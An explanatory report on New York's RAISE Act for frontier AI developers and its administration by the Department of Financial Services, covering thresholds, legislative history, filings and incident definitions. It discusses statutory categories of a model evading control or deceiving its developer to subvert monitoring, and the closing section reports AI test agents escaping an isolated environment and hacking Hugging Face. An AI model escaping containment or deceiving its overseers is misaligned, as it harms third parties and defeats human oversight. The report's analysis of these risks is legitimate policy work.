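# New York's Department of Financial Services as supervisor of frontier AI developers

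## What are the RAISE Act and the Department of Financial Services?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It requires companies that build these models to publish information about them and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest companies must also register, and must publish and follow a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office inside the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer it. DFS also regulates the state's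 banks and insurers.

The Act is chiefly a disclosure law. In the findings that open the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the legislature noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". It therefore made disclosure compulsory and standardized. The Act does not require a model to pass a safety test or get state approval before its release. However, a large developer must comply with the plan it has published, so much of the standard by which New York can judge the company comes from its own plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the Act closer to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence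 Act, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes some provisions as a marked departure. The law is Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, and its ten sections appear in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

### Which models and companies the law covers

The RAISE Act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

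That figure measures the computing that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. More computing has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. But a company that built an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing could stay outside the law.

Under the New York State Senate text, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If a model's first run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

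A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used, or intends to use, the amount of computing that defines a frontier model. "Person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, which seems to leave out government agencies. Since starting is enough, a company can become a frontier developer before the model exists if it intends to use that much computing. A business that rents access to a frontier model, or lightly adapts one that another company trained, does not appear to become a frontier developer, because it does not use that much computing on the model itself.

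The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue can come from any line of business, so a laboratory with no sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model as the subsidiary of a big retailer. An independent start-up that trained an identical model with investors' money would be only a frontier developer. It would still have to publish a short transparency report with each new model and report safety incidents, but it would not have to register or write a safety plan. When the law takes effect, 2026 revenue will be used to determine which companies are large.

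The Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so it covers a Californian company that offers its model to New Yorkers. It has no exception for developers that give their models away, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it.

Neither the law nor the state's announcement of the registration portal names any covered company, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are obvious candidates. The portal opened on 10 November 2026, and DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that file.

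### Catastrophic risk and the safety framework

The risks at which the Act aims are extreme ones. A catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate text, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute either to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

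- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts, with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software and lost jobs, fall outside this definition. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to sixty people in separate conversations and all of them were harmed, that would fall outside it too, because there would be no single incident and bad advice is not on the list of conduct. The definition is broader in two other ways. It covers risk, so a developer has to deal with a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. It also covers storage and use, so even a model that a company keeps for its own staff can pose a catastrophic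 risk.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer whose model gives out a weapon recipe could therefore point to a textbook that contains it, but not to a competitor's chatbot. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Separately, the Act does not count lost equity value as property damage, so a fall of several billion dollars in share value would not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

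A large frontier developer must publish a written safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework" and defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The legislature fixed which harms the framework must address, but the company sets the thresholds at which it will treat a model's capabilities as dangerous and describes what it will do when a model reaches them. Two companies could set different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply. The definition of catastrophic risk also helps determine which events count as critical safety incidents, which every frontier developer must report to DIGIT.

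### Who is exempt

The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. A New York university that sold a frontier model as a commercial service probably could not claim the exemption for that service. A university in another state has no exemption, even for pure research, if its model operates in New York.

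The Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, and a related institute defined in the state's economic development law, without any such condition. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes Empire AI as a consortium linking academia, industry and government, and as part of the state's effort to lead in AI development. Few universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so neither exemption is likely to cover many frontier models at present.

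### What the Department of Financial Services is

DFS is a state agency formed from two older departments. Its current head, Kaitlin Asrow, told legislators in budget testimony that New York set up a Banking Department in 1851 and an Insurance Department in 1859 (Asrow, 2026, in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). A 2011 law merged the two into one financial regulator, according to the New York State Archives, and the new department began on 3 October of that year. It now supervises more than 3,100 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, according to its own figures, reported in *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026).

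Banks and insurers are the core of that population, but the department also licenses and supervises virtual-currency companies, oversees mortgage and student-loan servicers, and is preparing to license lenders that offer "buy now, pay later" credit. It also writes binding rules. In testimony on an earlier budget, the department described an emergency regulation that halted automatic yearly increases in check-cashing fees while its staff developed a new way to set them. By its count, the new fees saved New Yorkers more than $22 million in 2022 and 2023.

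The law that created DFS, New York State Senate's *Department of financial services* (2014), lists twelve goals for it. They include keeping the financial industries safe and sound, protecting depositors and policyholders, reducing fraud, and promoting economic development and the growth of financial firms in New York. None concerns the safety of a technology as such. Before the RAISE Act, DFS's work on AI dealt with firms that use it. In 2024, DFS issued guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, in customer service at virtual-currency companies, and in cybersecurity. The RAISE Act gives it responsibility for companies that make AI models, whether or not a bank uses those models.

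Asrow has led the department since 18 October 2025, when an appointment by Governor Hochul took effect, according to *Kaitlin Asrow*, a profile from the NAIC, the national association of insurance regulators. Asrow's title is still acting superintendent, as it was on 3 December 2026, when DFS asked banks, fintech companies and AI developers for information on AI agents that carry out tasks for consumers, a request reported in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026). Asrow joined DFS in 2022 from the Federal Reserve System, where the work included policy on financial technology and artificial intelligence, and then ran the division that regulates virtual currency.

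DIGIT's place in this structure is slightly ambiguous. Asrow told legislators in February 2026 that it would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", responsible for digital safety in general. The RAISE Act, however, places the office that administers it within the department and requires it to report to the superintendent.

### Supervision and enforcement

A financial regulator does two kinds of work, supervision and enforcement. Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm through filings, examinations and instructions, and does not require evidence that the firm has broken a rule. Enforcement is action against a firm for a violation, by fine, order or lawsuit.

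Suppose a bank runs its payments, customer records and fraud checks through one outside provider. As part of supervision, a DFS examiner who notices this in a routine examination can press the bank to arrange a fallback, even though nothing has gone wrong and the bank has broken no rule. If hackers later get into the bank's systems and DFS finds that the bank had neglected security measures that DFS regulations require, DFS can take enforcement action and fine the bank.

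Both parts of the example have real counterparts. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September 2026 DFS told firms to look for places where several critical functions depend on a single provider, which its earlier guidance on vendors had not covered. In an enforcement case, Order Express, a Chicago money-services business, agreed to pay DFS $250,000 for violations of the cybersecurity regulation that came to light after a 2022 ransomware attack, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*.

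Supervision and enforcement support each other. An examiner may find a violation that leads to a fine, and the possibility of a fine gives firms more reason to comply with an examiner's requests. Still, the department's founding statute lists them as separate goals, with enforcement of the banking and insurance laws in one clause and safety and soundness "through responsible regulation and supervision" in another. They also require different resources. Supervision requires permanent staff who know the firms, as well as routine channels for information. One such channel is DFS Connect, an online portal that Insurance Journal (2025) described at its launch as a single place for the department's dealings with regulated firms and consumers. DFS began running its banking and virtual-currency examinations through the portal in February 2026.

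Enforcement is much easier to see from outside than supervision because it produces published orders and penalties. DFS reports $575 million in penalties over the past five years. Supervision often succeeds by preventing failures, which outsiders seldom learn about. Asrow describes both kinds of work in the virtual-currency division, which tripled its regulatory staff and issued eleven pieces of guidance, and also collected more than $200 million through enforcement actions.

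The RAISE Act divides this work between DIGIT and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, an elected official outside DFS. DIGIT receives the filings and can write rules, but most penalties require a lawsuit by the attorney general. James announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

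## How did a financial regulator come to oversee frontier AI?

The first version of the RAISE bill gave oversight to the attorney general alone. Developers would have sent their safety documents to the attorney general, who could have sued those that broke the law. Before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, it added the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as a second recipient of those documents. DFS first appears in the record in December 2025, after about ten days of negotiations between Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores.

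Hochul signed the June text that December, with agreed terms for replacing it. The replacement became law in March 2026. Descriptions of the Act from around the time of the signing often mix the two versions.

| Stage | Who receives filings | Who enforces | Maximum penalties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | Attorney general | Attorney general | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | Yearly |
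| Passed, June 2025 | Attorney general; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | None |
| Signed, December 2025 | As in June, with a new DFS office agreed | Attorney general | As in June, with $1 million, then $3 million agreed | None |
| Amended, March 2026 | DFS office | Attorney general; DFS office for registration failures | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures | None |

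### The bill of March 2025

Bores introduced the Assembly's bill on 5 March 2025, according to the AI law database AGORA's entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Gounardes introduced the Senate's bill on 27 March. The Senate text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied mainly to "large developers", which it defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing a frontier model, such a company had to adopt a written safety protocol, the forerunner of today's safety framework. It had to publish the protocol with redactions, send the attorney general a copy and show the unredacted version on request. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

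The company also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would see unredacted documents, judge the company's compliance and internal controls, record any violations and sign a report, which the company then had to publish, again with redactions. Since the bill created no state office to check on developers, the auditor was the closest thing in it to a supervisor, because the audit would take place whether or not anything had gone wrong.

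The bill let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 5% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for a later one. A company that had spent $400 million on computing for those models would have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill also protected employees who disclosed dangers. A company that retaliated against them could have had to pay each one a penalty of up to $10,000.

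Its most far-reaching clause banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least one hundred deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by an AI model acting largely on its own.

### How the audit disappeared

The legislature amended the bill on 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to the bill's page on the legislative tracker Open States, *S 6953*. The 9 June text, an amended print of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains no audit requirement. So legislators dropped the requirement themselves in one of those two amendments, six months before Hochul negotiated over the bill.

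*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, wrongly lists a yearly independent audit among the requirements of the law that Hochul signed. It names the homeland security division as the recipient of the audit report, which matches neither the March text nor the 9 June text. If that detail comes from the 3 June print, the audit requirement survived the first round of amendments and was removed in the second. The error could also be a simple mix-up.

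At the same time, legislators removed the protections for employees and the duty on companies about to become large developers to publish a safety protocol before training began. They also replaced the percentage fines with fixed ceilings of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same maximum fine for a company that has spent $200 million on computing. Above that, the fixed ceilings are lower, so the biggest spenders gained most, and the maximum fine for a company that had spent $400 million was halved.

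These amendments added the homeland security division to the bill. Developers would send their published protocols and incident reports to the division and the attorney general, and on request would have to show a protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The division had no other function under the bill and could not write rules, impose fines or charge fees. The attorney general could sue, but the June text made no agency a supervisor, so DFS did not take over that role from Homeland Security.

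The ban on unreasonably risky deployment survived, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine, so in principle a judge could have stopped a model's release.

### What the industry asked for

The bill passed 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate, according to vote counts in *RTFB the RAISE Act* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025). Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it before the vote. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups".

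That complaint was hard to defend on the text of the bill, which applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training. Mowshowitz cited a projection, generated by OpenAI's model o3-pro, that about six American companies would be training models on that scale by 2029 and about six more would be making costly copies of them. Another complaint was that a 72-hour deadline would distract a company during an emergency. Mowshowitz answered that two sentences would satisfy the requirement, which seems fair because the bill asked only for the date, the reason the incident qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened.

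The lobbying changed after California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA, or SB 53) on 29 September 2025. AI companies and start-ups then urged New York to copy California's milder law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). They argued that uniform state laws would give the industry certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This was a better argument than the one about start-ups, because the same few companies would otherwise have faced two definitions of a reportable incident and two tests of which developers count as large. But uniformity is no reason to prefer the weaker of two laws, and the main advantage of California's law was that it had passed first.

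Bores, who was running for Congress, also faced personal pressure. In December a pro-AI political action committee, Leading the Future, began running advertisements in the district saying the RAISE Act would "crush jobs". The sponsors' announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says that opponents spent "millions" against the bill but gives no breakdown.

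### The bargain of December 2025

The bill reached Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after it passed. A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto it, or sign it on condition that the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. In 2025 Hochul vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills that the legislature had passed, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

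Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act replaced the whole text with wording almost identical to California's. It removed the ban on risky releases and extended the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an early stalemate, in which Hochul treated the proposal as a best offer and the legislators could not accept it. She had ten days to act, not counting Sundays. The two sides reached a deal on 19 December and she signed that day, eight days after President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws.

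In the approval memo that accompanied her signature, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection has some merit. The June text required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and avoid "unreasonable risk", and left a court to work out what those words meant for an AI company. The replacement lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, which is easier to check. However, vagueness does not explain all of the changes, because the replacement also dropped a specific duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

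The memo set out the terms Hochul and the legislature had agreed on: published frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours, and a new office to receive the reports. According to the memo, if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer could describe in its incident report the limits of what it knew. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as a way to soften liability. The amending bill has no such clause, but it would not stop a developer from adding the explanation.

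Hochul got most of what she asked for. The final law used California's text as its base, dropped the ban, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. She had reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million, but the sponsors secured a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. They also kept the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that developers report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened.

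Some of their other gains were small changes in wording. A framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, rather than how it would approach the risk, as in Hochul's draft. The change makes it harder for a company to satisfy the law with a statement of general principles. Gounardes also pointed to the new office, which has broader authority than any body under California's law, and called the result "the strongest law in the country". That claim is defensible as a comparison with California, but the bill that Gounardes and Bores had passed in June was a good deal stronger. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

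### What the amendment took out and put in

Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, two days later. The amendment repeals the whole June article and replaces it with a new one. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The most significant provision lost is the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The version in New York State Senate (2026) instead requires developers to describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to publish summaries of the results. Releasing a model despite alarming results is a violation only if it breaks the developer's own framework. This version also drops the separate duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk and the clause that let the attorney general seek an injunction.

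The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but covers fewer events. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may never learn of a theft that raises the risk of critical harm but hurts nobody.

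The amended law also identifies large developers by revenue, whereas the June text used their spending on computing. City & State notes that many advanced developers raise large sums from investors but earn little, and that a spending test would also have covered companies in China and elsewhere that tend to have lower revenue. The June text also covered models made by knowledge distillation if the distillation cost more than $5 million. In this process, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one to get similar abilities cheaply. The amended law has no equivalent provision, so a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training passes the general computing threshold.

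The amendments narrowed the state's access to documents. The earlier version would have let the attorney general and the homeland security division demand a nearly unredacted safety protocol. The amended law requires a developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but gives the DFS office no express right to see it. A developer must now describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a large developer must disclose in its transparency reports how far they were involved. Neither provision requires a company to commission an audit.

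The new text is broader than the old in a few respects. The casualty threshold fell from one hundred people to more than fifty. Developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic information, whereas the June bill placed duties only on large developers. The largest companies must also regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

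The amendment also postponed the Act's effective date to 1 January 2027. Under its original terms, the Act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the June text, with its ban and its $30 million fines, seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

### Why DFS?

The state has said what the new office is for, but it does not appear to have explained publicly why the office belongs in DFS. The approval memo, in the passage that DWT quotes, refers to "a new office" that will receive reports and help with transparency and safety, but does not name a department. Hochul's press release names DFS and gives the office's purpose as "to ensure AI frontier model transparency". The amending bill opens with ten legislative findings, several of them on the value of disclosure and incident reporting,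 but none mentions a financial regulator. In their announcement, the sponsors praise the office for having its own staff duties and income from fees on developers, but an office in almost any department could have these.

No record explains why DFS was chosen over the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The omission is odd, because both texts under consideration in December gave a role to an emergency agency. The June bill named the New York division, and the California law that Hochul copied sends incident reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It is also unclear who first suggested DFS. The sponsors counted the office among their gains over California, which suggests that they pressed for one, but they may have had no view on which department should house it.

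The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and says it may seek a similar position in AI. This is the firm's forecast of how DFS might use its powers, and the state has not given it as a reason for choosing DFS. The December agreement added duties that were not in the June bill, which were to register companies, charge them for the cost of oversight and write rules for them. A more practical explanation may be that DFS already licenses firms and writes rules for them, whereas the homeland security division's role in the June bill was to receive documents. This is only an inference from the text, and it leaves open whether experience with banks carries over to AI developers.

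Under both 2025 texts, incident reports went straight to the attorney general, who could sue over them. They now go to DFS, which must consider passing them on to the attorney general "as appropriate" but does not have to do so. DFS may also send them to other government bodies, so the homeland security division could still receive a report that the June bill would have sent it automatically.

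## What must developers file, and what does the office do with it?

The RAISE Act requires five kinds of document from the developers it covers. Developers file three with DIGIT: a disclosure statement, regular summaries of the risk from models used internally, and reports of critical safety incidents. They publish the other two, the safety framework and the transparency report, on their own websites, where DIGIT and the public can read them. The public will therefore see a good deal about how developers plan to manage catastrophic risk but very little about safety incidents.

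| Document | Who owes it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that file |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027, with a yearly review | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | By the release of each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
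| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | No |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | No, apart from anonymized information in a yearly report from 2028 |

### Registration and the portal

A large frontier developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Under the New York State Senate text, the statement must list every name the company does business under, the addresses of its main office and each New York office, its owners, and three contacts for inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. DIGIT designs the form and can require more information.

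How much a developer must reveal about its owners depends on whether its shares trade publicly. A privately held developer must list everyone who has a stake of 5% or more, or had one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. An investor who sold a 6% stake in a private developer in 2024 would therefore appear in its January 2027 filing, while an investor with 30% of a listed one would not. Investors with more than 5% of a listed American company already have to report their stakes to the federal securities regulator, which makes this difference less important. It is unclear which rule applies to a private subsidiary of a listed company.

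A developer must renew its statement at least every two years, and sooner if the frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A new investor with a 5% stake would probably count as a material change, so a private company that raises money often could have to renew several times in two years.

Some companies will have to register later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 will become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It will need a statement on file that day, possibly before its accountants have finalized its 2027 revenue.

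WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that registration would begin in November, and DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November. The portal is behind a login, as Bot Mutiny notes, so outsiders cannot see who has used it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register but does not report that either has. No developer is publicly known to have registered. The list that DIGIT must publish should show who has registered, although the Act sets no date for publishing it.

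That list must leave out the contacts' details. The Act does not otherwise restrict what DIGIT may include, so DIGIT could publish the owners' names. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could request a disclosure statement, and DIGIT would have to release it unless a general exception applied, such as the one for trade secrets.

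### The documents that developers publish

The safety framework is the longest of the five documents and must cover ten subjects. The company must explain how it sets and tests its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside evaluators and manages risk from its own internal use of models. The remaining subjects are cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the handling of critical safety incidents, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and updates to the framework.

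Suppose a company's framework defines one threshold as the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. The framework commits the company to testing for that ability before every release and to putting a filter on hacking requests for any model found to have it. Releasing such a model without the filter would violate the framework and therefore the Act, but the same release might be lawful if the framework had never mentioned a filter.

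*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically holding back a model that failed an independent safety test. The Act does not require that commitment, but outsiders can compare the companies' conduct with their written frameworks.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it. If a change is material, the company has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can weaken a safeguard and tell the public up to a month later. The justification does not have to satisfy DIGIT or anyone else, so the main restraint is the embarrassment of explaining the change in public.

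DIGIT has no express duty to review the frameworks, but the state seems to intend a review. On the day the portal opened, Governor Hochul announced that a new research center at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus would work with DIGIT on one. The Act requires companies only to publish their frameworks, although 張 describes the center as reviewing frameworks that companies submit. DIGIT may consider a rule that would make companies send copies. Until it adopts one, reviewers will work from the redacted versions on the companies' websites.

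Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, by the time it deploys the model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but these details don't show whether the model is dangerous.

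Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under their frameworks. A developer can include all of this in a system card or model card, the documents that many AI companies already publish with a new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the framework and transparency report requirements as identical to California's, so companies that already comply there should have little new to write.

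The duty to publish a transparency report has two limits. First, it applies only to deployed models, and a model does not count as deployed if the company keeps it for its own staff or gives outsiders access mainly to test it. Second, large developers decide in their own frameworks how much a model must change before it counts as substantially modified, so a company that sets a high threshold could release a series of updates under one report. Smaller developers have no framework, and the Act gives them no other test.

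Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. DIGIT has no express right to see the full text, so it may find it hard to tell whether a redaction was necessary.

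The Act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. These bans are not limited to the published documents, so they could apply to a blog post or a chief executive's interview. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

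### Summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Since an internal model needs no transparency report, the public may not know it exists. The Act deals with this by requiring each large frontier developer to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models.

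The summaries are due every three months, so the first should arrive around the end of March 2027. A developer can propose a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it.

A company must summarize "any" risk assessment it makes, but the Act does not set how often it must make one, which is the requirement's weak point. The company's framework must explain how it assesses risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. However, a company whose framework provided for one such assessment a year might have nothing new to send in the other three quarters. DIGIT's control over the schedule would not help much, because changing when summaries are due does not oblige a company to do more testing.

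DIGIT must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and must restrict access to authorized staff. The Act does not expressly require it to review them. It also does not have to respond, so a company that reports an alarming result may hear nothing back.

The clause exempting these documents from public records requests appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use that developers make under section 1421 of the Act, but section 1422 is what requires developers to send the summaries. Someone who wanted a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. A court would probably reject that argument, because the Act elsewhere requires DIGIT to receive the summaries confidentially. DIGIT could recommend this simple correction to the Act in its annual report.

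### Reports of critical safety incidents

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief test stops a company from postponing the deadline by leaving its investigation open. If engineers had convincing evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if nobody yet knew the cause.

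The report is short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident was connected with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but does not have to. DIGIT could therefore receive a few sentences written in the first three days and nothing afterwards. The Act allows DIGIT to consider a rule requiring further information after an incident, which would be a sensible early use of its rulemaking power.

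If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be DIGIT, which has no emergency service. The developer seems to have to file the 72-hour report with DIGIT as well.

DIGIT can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard in place of New York's, as Davis Polk notes. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Even a guidance document can qualify. A developer that chose this route would declare its intention to DIGIT and send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it files the original. If the developer failed to meet the federal standard, it would also violate New York's law.

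The Act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

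The first three definitions require that harm has already happened, though one injured person is enough for stolen weights and loss of control. Deception is the only kind of incident a developer must report before anyone has been hurt or anything damaged. Three of the four definitions are therefore better suited to recording accidents than to warning of them, although the legislature stated in its findings that incident reporting keeps public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

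### Would the Hugging Face breakout have counted?

An incident from July 2026 shows how narrow the definitions are. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity capabilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity for the test. According to Narayan, the agents escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI owed New York no report because the RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it probably would not owe one even if the same thing happened in 2027.

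The definitions apply only if the research model passes the computing threshold for a frontier model and has a link to New York. An advanced system seems likely to pass the threshold, but whether this one does is not public knowledge. OpenAI had not released the model to anyone, so the link to New York might depend on whether staff or computers in the state had worked on it. A company that kept an internal model entirely out of the state could argue that the Act did not cover that model.

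Even if the Act applied, the incident would not qualify as a theft of weights, because the definition requires death or bodily injury and Narayan's account includes neither. Hugging Face does store the weights of many models, so a break-in there could conceivably expose some.

Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened, because OpenAI meant the agents to stay isolated and they did not. However, this kind of incident also requires an injury, so a developer could lose control of a model that then breaks into another company and still have nothing to report under this heading.

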